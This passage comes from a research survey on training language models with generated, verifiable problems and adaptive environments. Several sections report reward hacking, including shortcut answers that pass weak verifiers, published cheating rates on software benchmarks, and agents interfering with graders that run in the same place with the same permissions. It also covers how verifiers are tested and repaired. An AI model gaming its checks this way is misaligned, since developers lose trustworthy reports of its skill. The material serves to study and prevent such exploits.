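The size of the effect may not carry over to GRPO. Zhang and colleagues used an older algorithm that compares each result with a prediction of how well the network should do, so failing an impossible task can discourage correct actions. Under GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward, an impossible task gives no update and only wastes computation, though the waste would be large if half the tasks were impossible. With partial credit, GRPO would also learn from impossible tasks, and it might learn to go further down paths that cannot lead to a solution.

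### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

A verifier that wrongly accepts answers does more damage than one that wrongly rejects them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on decimal arithmetic with deliberately faulty verifiers. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a particular format, the model stopped using that format and took longer to reach about the same accuracy as with a perfect verifier. Random errors at moderate rates also only delayed learning.

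Verifiers that consistently accepted certain kinds of wrong answers had lasting effects on training. One accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50, it was accepting almost every wrong answer, so nearly all the rewards were equal and learning stalled. Other verifiers accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. In one case, the model added the word to mostly sound reasoning, and its accuracy levelled off early. In another, with a different word, the model changed how it answered, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The verifier's error rate at the start of training didn't predict which would happen.

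These errors would also make a rule for raising the difficulty unreliable. If a verifier rejected 15% of correct answers at random, even a perfect policy would pass RLVE's 90% check only about once in 23 tries. If the policy had instead found an answer that the verifier always accepted, the difficulty would rise at every check, which would look like rapid progress.

Wrongly accepted answers also matter more as problems get harder, because fewer correct answers compete with them. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones:

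| Solve rate | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 8% |
| 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 91% |

This is the situation before the policy has learned anything from the verifier's errors. A verifier that is good enough for easy problems may mostly reward mistakes on very hard ones. This is a reason to raise difficulty in small steps, so that the solve rate doesn't fall too far. It is also a reason not to use hundreds of rollouts per problem to reach problems the policy solves once in a hundred tries, unless the verifier is almost perfect.

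Some studies find that a trained model makes only the errors the untrained model already made, and others find that training amplifies those errors. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, suggest that the outcome depends on how many problems share the same flaw. They trained a tiny network on 64 single-digit multiplications, using a verifier that accepted the correct answer and some chosen wrong ones. They varied the number of problems for which it accepted the same wrong answer.

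Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer passed on only one problem, training cut this to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer passed on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16%. That average is too uncertain to count as a rise, but the share clearly rose in runs with a higher learning rate. This happens because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, so a wrong answer becomes less likely on all of them each time it fails on one, and more likely each time it passes.

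A disadvantage of generated problems is that a bug in a verifier program can affect every problem the environment produces, while a misprint in a collected answer key affects only one. Li and colleagues' network is very small and its task is artificial, so the strength of the effect in large models is an open question.

A model's reward can also rise while its skill falls. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which they could calculate the true score exactly. A model had to name the features of a request that led a set of access rules to allow or block it. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so a program could work out exactly which features mattered in each case. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against several imperfect verifiers and recorded both the true score and the reported score. The true score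 started at 0.731.

| Verifier used in training | Score it reported | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | same as true score | 0.871 |
| Ignores unnecessary features | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |

Training with the second verifier led the model to name more features than it needed. Training with the third had little effect, since the model already got nearly every decision right, and 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal.

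### Whether stronger models do this more

Reward hacking can grow during training. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied puzzles in which a model has to find a rule that explains a set of labelled examples. A simple verifier checks only whether the answer gives the right label to each example, so a list of the examples passes as well as a general rule does. A stricter verifier renames the objects and tests the answer again, and only a general rule passes. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one with each verifier. Partway through training, the copy trained with the simple verifier began to pass without finding rules, and the gap between its simple and strict scores kept widening. The gap stayed close to zero for the copy trained with the strict verifier.

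They also tested finished models. Those trained on checked answers, including GPT-5, used the shortcut, while several models without that training never did. Across all the models, shortcuts turned up 40 times in the ten easier levels and 458 times in the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini used no shortcuts at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. The results come from a single kind of puzzle, but they suggest that reward hacking may become more common in an adaptive environment as its levels get harder.

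In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) found a similar effect of training across eight varied settings. They compared four models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. All four exploited flaws in their instructions or scoring more often after training, by 32% to 170%. The increase averaged 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some of the models struggled before this training to get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

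Across successive commercial models, the pattern is less regular. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, at the company Scale AI, examined 3,810 attempts that had passed their benchmarks' automatic checks. They looked for clear evidence that the agent had knowingly gained credit in a way the task didn't allow. These are the results on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, as a share of the tasks each model passed:

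| Developer | Earlier model | Middle model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The rise fits what others saw. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, recorded a higher cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had evaluated. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could handle ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating attempts.

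The later fall shows that greater capability doesn't have to bring more reward hacking. For Anthropic's models, the fall can't be explained by the newer model passing fewer tasks, because the rate fell from 67% to 11% on the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed. Still, Luo and colleagues didn't run the models under identical conditions, and we can't tell from the fall what the developers changed. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, the rate was slightly higher for Fable 5.1 (3%) than for Fable 5 (1.5%). Such differences between benchmarks are typical. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games with planted flaws and found that a model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another.

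### Testing and repairing the verifier

An agent with a command line may be able to interfere with the program that marks it, unlike a policy that only writes text. The largest group of exploits the *K2-Horizon* team found came from running the agent and the verifier in the same place with the same permissions. After the team restricted the agent's permissions and had the verifier secure the reward before marking, later audits found no more of these exploits. The team also found verifiers that tested only a fixed sample of cases, which an agent could pass by memorizing outputs. An environment that generates new cases for every problem largely avoids this.

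Some faults can be detected before training. Every *K2-Horizon* task must give zero to empty, wrong, truncated and partly correct answers. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) looks for errors in verifiers by fuzzing, which tests software with large numbers of unusual inputs. Arunkumar and colleagues gave each of their verifiers pairs of explanations of known quality and counted how often it preferred the worse one. The verifier that checked only the decision preferred the worse explanation half the time, the rate expected by chance, and the one that ignored unnecessary features did so 21% of the time. Together with a short trial run, this test predicted how training would go wrong, but the amount of damage varied from one set of runs to another.

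Other methods work during or after training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) corrects the policy's updates using a sample of audited answers. When a language model's reward was rising while its accuracy fell, the correction reversed the trend. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues changed the instructions instead. Telling a model not to exploit a particular feature, or letting it give up on a task it couldn't do, made exploits much rarer but didn't eliminate them.

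Repairing a verifier once may not be enough. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) had three leading models search for exploits in 1,860 agent tasks and found them in 22%. Many tasks had several, so blocking one left others open. When Luo and colleagues repaired three faulty tasks, one patch stopped the recorded exploit, but agents could still reach the same hidden information by another route. The researchers therefore ran new attempts after each repair and judged them by the original standard. After the final patches, no attempt reached the hidden information, and every pass was legitimate.

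Which errors are fixed also matters. In Li and colleagues' experiment, two patches that removed equally many errors led to final accuracies up to 38 points apart. The more useful patch removed wrong answers that the model already tended to give on many problems. Those tendencies change during training, so a long-running environment needs new audits against the current policy.

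## Whether practice on generated problems transfers

Even a perfect verifier ensures only that the policy gets better at the problems it practises. Skills such as sorting numbers by hand have little use in a language model, so this training is worthwhile only if the policy also improves on tasks it didn't train on, which researchers call transfer. Transfer to competition mathematics, programming or work with real software is harder than transfer to other generated puzzles, and it matters more.

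### From 1 environment to 256

One environment can generate unlimited problems, but they all exercise the same few skills. Harder multiplication problems have longer numbers, so the policy learns to track digits accurately over more steps. Multiplication never requires it to try a case, find that it fails and go back, so it gets no practice at that. When a policy trains on many environments, a habit that helps in most of them is rewarded much more often than a trick that works in only one. This is a plausible reason to expect varied practice to transfer better.

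Zeng and colleagues tested the idea on RLVE's 400 environments. They held out 50 for testing at difficulty levels 0 to 4, the same 50 they used to compare adaptive and static difficulty. From the rest they built four training collections, each containing all the smaller ones. The smallest has only multiplication. The collection of 4 adds division, sorting and a number game, the collection of 16 adds tasks such as satisfiability and finding shortest paths, and the largest has 256 environments. They trained four models on each collection with the same settings. One had no earlier training in reasoning, one had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and two, including ProRL-1.5B-v2, had already gone through reinforcement learning.

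Each larger collection raised every model's accuracy on the 50 held-out environments. Multiplication problems never run out, so a shortage can't explain why the smallest collection did worst. Zeng and colleagues conclude that developers should add new kinds of environment ("environment scaling") and that more problems of the same kind can't replace them.

The held-out environments are fairly close to the training ones, though. All 400 come from the same team and ask for short answers in similar formats. Some are also very similar tasks. For example, the test includes CountdownClose and DoubleStackSorting, while the collection of 256 includes CountdownEqual and SingleStackSorting. A larger collection is more likely to contain something similar to a given test task, so part of the gain probably comes from practice on similar puzzles. The test levels also favour the largest collection, because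 a policy that trains on 256 environments moves up slowly and spends much of its time near levels 0 to 4, whereas one that trains only on multiplication soon moves on to long numbers.

Practice in a single environment can also transfer, though the gains probably stop growing before long. In *SATURN*, training on satisfiability problems alone raised scores on outside benchmarks, but the smaller model's gains then stalled.

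### Two tests on outside benchmarks

Zeng and colleagues then trained on all 400 environments and tested on six benchmarks from outside the suite. Four consist of competition mathematics problems: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, OMEGA-500 and OlympiadBench. The others are LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

The main test started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, whose original training had stalled. About 1,100 GPU hours of training with RLVE raised the model's average score on the six benchmarks by 3.37 points. Continuing the original training for 3,600 GPU hours had raised it by 0.49 points, so the gain per GPU hour was more than 20 times as large with RLVE.

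The two runs differed in who ran them as well as in their problems. Zeng and colleagues did the RLVE training, while NVIDIA supplied the model that had continued on the original problems. *BroRL* had already shown that changing one setting, the number of rollouts, could restart progress on the same kinds of task. Some of RLVE's advantage may therefore come from how Zeng and colleagues trained the model rather than from the generated problems.

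The original problem set also included the Reasoning Gym puzzles, so ProRL-1.5B-v2 had been trained on many kinds of generated puzzle before RLVE began. The further gain could come from new kinds of puzzle, adaptive difficulty or both, and this test can't separate the two effects.

The other test trained two copies of OpenThinker3-1.5B with the same settings. This model had learned to reason from worked solutions and had no reinforcement learning for reasoning. One copy trained on RLVE and the other on DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 hard mathematics problems. The RLVE copy scored about 2 points higher on average.

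As expected, RLVE led on programming and reasoning puzzles, which DeepMath-103K doesn't cover. More interestingly, it also led on two mathematics benchmarks, OMEGA-500 and OlympiadBench, and was about level with DeepMath-103K on the AIME contests, where its best score was roughly one point higher. Puzzles that weren't designed for mathematics competitions prepared this small model for these mathematics tests at least as well as a large set of mathematics problems did.

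Zeng and colleagues also point out that DeepMath-103K took about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU hours to build. Their own environments took a lot of expert labour, but they don't estimate its cost. They don't report a training run on a mixture of puzzles and mathematics problems, which a developer with access to both would probably use.

### Larger models

Both of those tests used models with 1.5 billion parameters. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained three larger Qwen3 models on RLVE's environments for 400 iterations each. These runs were a baseline for their own method, in which a model writes its own environments. The table gives scores before and after RLVE training, by number of parameters. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and the last row averages four groups of Reasoning Gym puzzles.

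| Benchmark | 4 billion | 8 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 47.4 → 49.6 | 67.1 → 69.6 | 61.5 → 56.9 |
| AIME 2026 | 58.3 → 62.1 | 71.2 → 75.0 | 73.5 → 69.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 55.9 → 57.3 | 59.4 → 61.6 | 70.4 → 69.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.1 → 35.9 | 46.3 → 47.4 | 43.2 → 42.5 |
| Reasoning Gym | 28.6 → 33.8 | 38.7 → 44.2 | 38.3 → 46.3 |

The two smaller models improved on all eight benchmarks. The largest improved only on the puzzles, where it gained about eight points, more than either of the others. It lost 4.6 and 3.7 points on the two AIME contests and a little on science and programming. Its average still rose by 2.8 points, but only because half the benchmarks are puzzles. Reasoning Gym is also similar to RLVE's training problems, since both include Sudoku and Countdown.

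Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had little reason to get the best out of RLVE. On the other hand, they followed its official settings for sampling and difficulty, and Natasha Jaques is an author of both papers. The following explanations for the fall are hypotheses, and nobody has tested them:

- The settings may not suit a larger model. Zeng and colleagues developed them on models with at most 7 billion parameters, and a learning rate that works at that size might damage skills that a bigger model already has.
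- The 30-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts, which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. Reinforcement learning may be less stable on such models. However, the same model kept its AIME scores when Liu and colleagues trained it on a fixed pool of environments that it had written itself, so the design can't be the whole explanation.
- Liu and colleagues let the 8-billion-parameter model reason at length before answering, but not the largest one. They didn't let the smallest one do so either, though, and its AIME scores rose.
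- Practice on puzzles may wear away mathematical skill, and a strong model has more of it to lose. But the 8-billion-parameter model began with a higher AIME 2025 score than the largest one and still improved.
- The choice of checkpoint may matter. In their other comparisons, Liu and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best average over the eight benchmarks. If they did the same here, they may have picked one where large puzzle gains outweighed losses in mathematics.
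- The fall may be a matter of chance. Each AIME score averages 32 attempts at every problem, so luck in the test is unlikely to account for drops of this size. Luck in training might, because the paper gives no spread between runs.

Like RLVE, a fixed pool of environments written by GPT-5.5 failed to improve this model's competition mathematics. After training on the pool, the model scored 59.9 on AIME 2025 and 72.8 on AIME 2026, both slightly below where it started, although its science score rose by almost four points. Generated puzzles may do little for this model's competition mathematics, and RLVE may be an unusually bad case.

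This run leaves RLVE's benchmark gains supported only up to 8 billion parameters, though one run at one size doesn't show that transfer disappears in large models. The run also shows how adaptive training can fail unnoticed. If the policy keeps passing its checks, the difficulty rises and the learning signal stays healthy, even while the skills people want get worse. A developer can catch this only by testing on outside tasks during training.

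Others have taken the same approach. *TRON* (2026) presents a suite of 520 environments for questions about images, with a rule that promotes the policy to harder levels. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes reinforcement learning at the frontier as training on an increasing diversity of tasks or environments. The company trained a later model, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), on all its environments together, including command-line work, software engineering, mathematics, safety and chat. A run that mixes so many sources can't show how much generated puzzles contribute.

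### Generated and real coding problems

In a study from Meta, *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison. They trained models on programming problems and tested them on both programming and mathematics. They first checked whether more real problems would help, but Qwen3-8B-Base's performance levelled off early whether it trained on 25,000 real coding problems or 81,000.

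They then had another model, GPT-OSS 120B, write problems for four environments:

| Environment | What the policy has to do |
|---|---|
| Induction | Write a program that fits examples of inputs and outputs |
| Deduction | Work out what a given program will output |
| Abduction | Find an input that makes a program give a certain output |
| Fuzzing | Find a valid input that makes a test fail |

One group of runs trained on 20,000 induction problems, and another trained on 5,000 problems from each of four environments. The mixture clearly improved the mathematics scores, although none of the training problems were about mathematics. On LiveCodeBench, the policy trained on the mixture solved slightly fewer problems at the first attempt but more within ten attempts. Training on induction alone had improved results on the easy programming problems but worsened them on the medium ones, and the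 mixture avoided this trade-off.

After training on a mixture of 20,000 generated problems from the four environments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did better in mathematics and solved more programming problems within ten attempts than after training on 25,000 real coding problems.

This supports the finding from RLVE's nested collections, and the mathematics tests are much further from the training tasks than RLVE's held-out puzzles were. But Sancaktar and colleagues tried only one set of four environments. In Deduction, the policy has to calculate step by step, which is closer to mathematics than writing a program is, so that environment might account for much of the gain. The researchers also trained the models to answer without writing out their reasoning, and the results may differ for models that write it out.

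Their largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, gave a different result from RLVE's at 30 billion parameters. They compared training on 25,000 real problems with training on the same problems plus 20,000 generated ones, for the same number of steps. Adding the generated problems tended to improve both programming and mathematics, although there were only two runs of each kind. Unlike in RLVE, training still included real problems and the generated ones resembled them, and either difference could explain why the larger model's mathematics didn't suffer. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the same addition helped with programming but left mathematics unchanged or slightly worse.

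Another of their experiments is relevant to raising difficulty step by step. They built 1,012 chains, each with an easy, a medium and a hard problem about the same task. In one chain, the easy problem is to find the angle between two compass bearings, the medium one is to find the smallest sector that covers a list of bearings, and the hard one is to find such a sector at every point in a network. As a control, they used unrelated problems with the same mix of difficulties.

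Policies trained on the chains solved more of the medium and hard training problems than the control. On outside benchmarks, the chains improved results only modestly, and only when training moved sharply from one difficulty to the next. Easier versions of a task can therefore help a policy solve the hard version without making it much better at other problems. The control problems also covered more topics, which may have offset some of the benefit of the chains.

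### How quickly the gains shrink

If variety helps, developers need to know when adding more stops being worthwhile. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *EnvFactory* with 85 environments they built for agents. Each simulates a service, such as an office program or a travel site, with a database and tools for reading and changing it. The environments have 842 tools in total. The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on random subsets of 50 and 75 environments and on the full set.

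Xu and colleagues tested the models on the multi-turn part of BFCL, which measures how well a model calls software tools over a conversation. Scores rose with each increase in the number of environments. Going from 50 to 75 environments raised scores more than going from 75 to 85, which they interpret as diminishing returns, perhaps because later environments repeat the logic of earlier ones.

However, the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the first would have brought two and a half times the gain if every environment were worth the same. If gains instead depended on percentage growth, the first step would have brought about three times as much, because the set grew by 50% and then by 13%. Under either assumption, we would expect a larger gain from the first step.

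The amount of training data presumably also rose with the number of environments, reaching 2,575 conversations for the full set. Much of the improvement came from imitating recorded solutions, before reinforcement learning began. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 33.5 before either stage, 44.25 after imitation and 48.5 after reinforcement learning.

Compared across systems, the number of environments does not reliably predict the score. Another project, AWM, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 526 environments, and it scored 40.75 on the same test. A third project, EnvScaler, used 191 environments. Its 4-billion-parameter model scored 45.00 and its 8-billion-parameter model scored 51.88, ahead of EnvFactory's 49.00. These projects also differed in their training data and methods.

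RLVE's collections are a little more informative because they cover a much wider range, and accuracy still rose from 16 environments to 256. But Zeng and colleagues tested no collections between those sizes and didn't compare 256 with 400, so their results can't show where the gains begin to shrink.

### New tasks or new rules

Counting environments also requires defining what an environment is. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, argue that researchers use "environment scaling" for three things: collecting more attempts at the same tasks, adding tasks under the same rules, and creating environments with new rules. They reserve the term for the third. They define the rules as the actions an agent can take, how the environment responds, what the agent can observe and what feedback it receives. Two environments with different code still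 count as the same if an agent couldn't tell them apart by acting in them.

By this definition, most of RLVE's 400 environments are new tasks, not new environments. In all of them, the policy reads a question, writes one answer and receives a score. Sudoku and sorting have different rules, but the question states them, so the policy never has to discover how its surroundings behave.

The argument for new rules is that adding tasks to one environment improves an agent's average result in that environment, while a developer who wants an agent to cope with unfamiliar software cares about its average result across many environments. The two can differ widely when the tools or the feedback change. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show that practice on new tasks fails to prepare an agent for new rules, and Zhang and colleagues report no experiments.

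EnvFactory's results offer a little evidence about transfer. One of its tests, τ²-bench, has an agent serve the customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 32% to 44% on the airline tasks but fell from 21.9% to 13.2% on the telephone tasks. The other two models also did worse on the telephone tasks, though one did only slightly worse. The telephone tasks differ from the others because the agent has to guide customers through changing settings on their own phones.

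The fall from 21.9% to 13.2% fits the idea that practice under one set of rules can fail under another. But the training environments covered travel and shopping, not a telephone company, so the unfamiliar subject could also be the cause. The fall is also small, at ten tasks out of 114.

Zhang and colleagues accept that new tasks may be enough for a product that always works through the same interface. A model that answers written questions is such a product, and RLVE's kind of variety may suit it well. An agent that has to move between unfamiliar programs also needs practice finding out how each one behaves. This requires environments that keep track of what the agent has done over many turns, which take much more work to write than a sorting puzzle.

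## Environments written by models

Writing environments by hand is slow, but Zeng and colleagues wrote all 400 of RLVE's that way because language models produced ambiguous questions, generators that made weak problems, and verifiers that were easy to break.

Models have become much better programmers since then, and several projects from 2026 use them to write part or all of an environment. The projects differ in which parts a model writes and in what checks the result.

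### From competition problems to environments

Xu and colleagues made SCALER's 2,739 environments out of programming competition problems. Such a problem comes with careful wording and with programs that solve it, so SCALER uses the wording as the template and a solving program as the verifier. Only the generator is missing, and a language model, GLM-4.6, writes it:

1. GLM-4.6 reads a problem and lists the quantities that set its size, such as the number of items in a list. SCALER drops the problem unless it has exactly one correct answer, which must be a number, a list or a piece of text.
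2. GLM-4.6 writes a function that takes a size and returns a random problem of that size.
3. SCALER runs several independent solutions on the function's output. If their answers differ, either the function is faulty or the problem has more than one correct answer, and SCALER rejects it.
4. SCALER calls the function many times at one size and rejects it if the answers vary too little, because the policy could then guess.
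5. A search finds the largest problem that still fits into the policy's prompt and that a solution can solve within the competition's time limit. SCALER divides the range up to that size into levels.

Xu and colleagues started with CodeContests, a public collection of programming problems. Filtering left 4,973 problems, and the pipeline turned 2,739 of them into environments. It used about 70 million tokens of model output, or roughly 26,000 per environment.

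People wrote the questions and the solutions, so the generator is the weak part. One of the examples that Xu and colleagues print shows how it can fail. The policy gets a list of numbers, may reverse the signs of a stretch at the start and a stretch at the end, and must find the largest possible total. The problem is nontrivial only if some numbers are negative, but the printed generator draws only numbers from 1 to 99, so the answer is always the sum of the list.

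In another problem, the policy may raise any note of a song by one step and must maximize the number of different notes. The printed generator draws only notes that already differ from each other, so the answer is always the number of notes. Step 4 should have rejected this generator, so the printed code may be a simplified version. But the generator for the first problem would pass both checks, because the solutions agree and the totals vary.

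Even so, Xu and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of environments for both of their models. They compared random subsets of 8, 64 and 512 environments with the full set, keeping the amount of training fixed. But the supply is limited because the pipeline needs competition problems to convert, and every environment it produces has a highest difficulty level.

### Making a task harder, easier or different

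In *Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model writes more of the environment. The tasks are for agents that use a command line, and each has an instruction, data files, a reference solution, tests, and a container, which is an isolated system for the agent to work in. A model creates new tasks by rewriting existing ones, called seeds. Common recipes change every seed in the same way, such as by adding constraints, even when the seed is already too hard for the policy.

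Envs-FORGE chooses the change to suit the policy. It first measures how often the current policy passes the seed task. It then considers making the task harder, easier, or different at a similar difficulty. Each of these can stay within the same skills or move to a neighbouring skill, which gives six options. The method assumes that a harder version with the same skills lowers the pass rate by 25 points and that an easier one raises it by 25. A move to a neighbouring skill has 65% of that effect. Each option then gets the score

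F = exp(−(q − 0.5)² / 0.08)

where q is the expected pass rate after the change. The score is highest when the policy should pass half the time. Wu and colleagues set up the choice as an integer program, a standard form of optimization over yes-or-no decisions. For a single seed, this amounts to taking the highest-scoring option that passes some basic checks.

| Pass rate on the seed | Chosen change | Expected pass rate |
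|---|---|---|
| 90% | Harder, same skills | 65% |
| 50% | Different, similar difficulty | 50% |
| 0% | Easier, same skills | 25% |

The easier versions, which Wu and colleagues call bridge tasks, matter most for seeds the policy never solves, because it learns nothing from those seeds under GRPO. To make one, the model might remove secondary systems from the task but keep the central skill. RLVE's levels help in the same way through a numerical difficulty setting, but a command-line task has no such setting, so a model has to find a smaller version of it.

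After the choice, the model rewrites all five parts together. A new task enters training if its reference solution passes its tests. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this check shows only that a task is internally consistent. One model writes both the solution and the tests, so a mistake that appears in both goes undetected, like the concordant bugs that the *K2-Horizon* team found. The check also doesn't measure difficulty. If a seed is far beyond the policy, its easier version may still have a pass rate of zero.

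Wu and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 35B on 100 tasks from each method. The first two benchmarks are versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, and the third tests software repair:

| Benchmark | Before training | Best fixed recipe | Envs-FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| tb-core | 40.0% | 46.8% | 49.2% |
| tb-2.0 | 23.0% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.4% | 75.8% | 77.1% |

A fixed recipe also produces most of the gain over the untrained model. Envs-FORGE beats the best recipe by 1.3 to 2.4 points, but Wu and colleagues didn't test their pipeline without the selection step, so it is uncertain how much choosing the change helps. They also chose the changes only once, before training, so the 100 tasks suited the initial policy and stayed the same as it improved.

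### A reward for the designer

In both of these projects, the model that writes environments is not trained on the results. A developer could train this model, the environment designer, by reinforcement learning, but that requires a reward for good environments. The obvious rewards, based on whether the policy succeeds or fails, don't work, because the designer could maximize a reward for failure by writing impossible tasks and a reward for success by writing trivial ones.

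Dennis and colleagues introduced PAIRED, a method for training game-playing agents, in 2020. PAIRED trains three networks together. One designs mazes, and the other two, the protagonist and the antagonist, try to solve them. The designer's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's, which estimates the protagonist's regret. The designer gets no reward for a maze with no exit, because both agents fail, or for an empty room, because both succeed. Its reward is highest for a maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't yet. Dennis and colleagues proved that when none of the three networks can do better by changing only its own strategy, the protagonist's policy minimizes its worst-case regret.

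A year earlier, POET had evolved obstacle courses alongside the simulated two-legged walkers that learned to cross them. In both systems, the designer could set only a few parameters, such as the positions of walls or the roughness of the ground. A language model has far more freedom because it can write any program.

### Self-play and its collapse

In 2025, researchers applied this idea to language models through self-play, in which a model trains on problems that it or a copy of it has written. In Absolute Zero, one model writes a short Python program with an input, then tries to predict the output in a separate attempt. In other tasks, it has to find the input or the program. The Python interpreter supplies the correct answer, and the model's reward for writing a problem is 1 minus the solve rate. Training starts from a single program that returns its input unchanged.

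R-Zero trains two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. It has no interpreter to check answers, so it treats the Solver's most common answer as correct. The Challenger gets the highest reward when the Solver's answers are most divided.

The gains from R-Zero level off after a few rounds. According to *R-Diverse*, they even shrink as self-play continues, because the questions repeat the same few patterns. This happens partly because R-Zero enforces variety only within a batch, so the Challenger can return to old kinds of question in later rounds, and partly because questions that differ on the surface can pose the same underlying problem.

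Self-play can also fail much more abruptly. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause using a task like Absolute Zero's, in which the solver predicts what a Python program will print. They varied the filter on programs and the solver's reward. The filter admitted either every program or only those that ran and gave the same output twice. The solver earned its reward either for the correct output or for agreeing with its other 15 attempts at the same problem. They repeated the experiment in a small programming language with 15 operations, where every program has one definite result. The figures below are accuracies after training, with ranges where they tried more than one reward for the writer.

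| Filter | Solver's reward | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Correct output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 to 0.63 |
| Off | Correct output | 0.002 to 0.006 | 0.50 to 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | 0.002 to 0.007 | 0.18 to 0.38 |
| Untrained model | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

With the filter on, a solver that never learned the right answers performed almost as well as one that had. With the filter off, every Python run collapsed, even those that rewarded correct output. The writer had filled the training set with programs whose output can change between executions, for example because it depends on the order in which Python stores a set's elements. This couldn't happen in the tiny language, where solvers rewarded for correct output stayed near the untrained score.

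A reward for agreement causes a different failure. Once all 16 attempts give the same answer, the reward is at its maximum even if that answer is wrong, and learning stops. Pu and colleagues found that this happened faster when the writer's reward used the true outputs. They attribute this to the clean, well-structured programs such a writer produces, on which the attempts more easily agree on a wrong answer.

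When the filter admitted just 5% of the faulty programs, the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44. The damage was hard to see because accuracy on the validation set held up until the filter admitted a much larger share. Filtering the tasks can keep self-play stable, but even with a perfect filter, learning reached a ceiling, which Pu and colleagues attribute to the writer's limited ability to come up with new problems.

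Hamish Ivison, one of the researchers behind RLVE, came to a similar view in a May 2026 blog post. According to Liu and colleagues' summary in their SPADE paper, a model given no outside material ended up writing a handful of nearly identical programs. Rewards for variety worked only until the model learned to exploit them. Giving the model outside documents delayed this collapse into near-identical programs the longest.

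*SPICE* (2025) had already used documents in this way. Its Challenger writes a question and answer based on a document, and its Reasoner has to answer the question without seeing the document. The answers come from a real text instead of a model's guess, and the questions can be as varied as the documents. But each task is still a single question with one answer.

### One model in two roles

SPADE, which Liu and colleagues published in August 2026, combines most of these ideas and applies them to whole environments. One language model plays both the designer and the agent, with a different prompt for each role. Its main version trains on games and works as follows:

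1. The designer gets a skill to exercise, such as spatial reasoning, along with a document and some earlier games from a memory of up to 200. It writes a new game as a Python program, which can hide information and last many turns. Each set has 24 games, eight for each of three skills, and the skills rotate among six.
2. A program starts each game and tries a few moves. If the game crashes, the designer tries again, up to five times.
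3. In a separate step, the designer reads the game's source code and writes a hint of a few sentences. The hint may give the main idea or strategy but not the answer.
4. The agent plays each game 16 times without the hint and 16 times with it. Regret is the average score with the hint minus the average score without it.
5. The agent trains on the same games for four steps, with the game's own score as its reward.
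6. The designer receives its reward, GRPO updates the model for both roles, and a new set of games replaces the old one.

The documents are 10,000 mathematics texts and 5,000 science texts, including web pages and textbooks. The memory records each game's regret, so the designer can write variations on games that the agent found hard.

SPADE compares the agent with a copy of itself that gets the hint, whereas PAIRED trains a second agent, the antagonist, for this comparison. If the hint makes no difference, the agent has probably either mastered the game already or the game is too hard for it.

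Regret is a flawed reward because it is highest when the agent always wins with the hint and never wins without it. The agent can't learn from such a game with GRPO, since all the attempts without the hint fail. SPADE therefore gives regret a weight of 0.4, and the other 0.6 depends on the agent's win rate without the hint. The designer gets this second part in full if the rate is between 0.4 and 0.6, and it shrinks to zero once the rate is 0.25 outside that band. The table applies these rules to some invented games, and assumes that a regret of 0.15 or more counts in full.

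| Game | Wins without hint | Wins with hint | Designer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Impossible | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Winnable only with the hint | 0% | 100% | 0.4 |
| Near the frontier | 50% | 80% | 1.0 |
| Decided by a coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0.6 |

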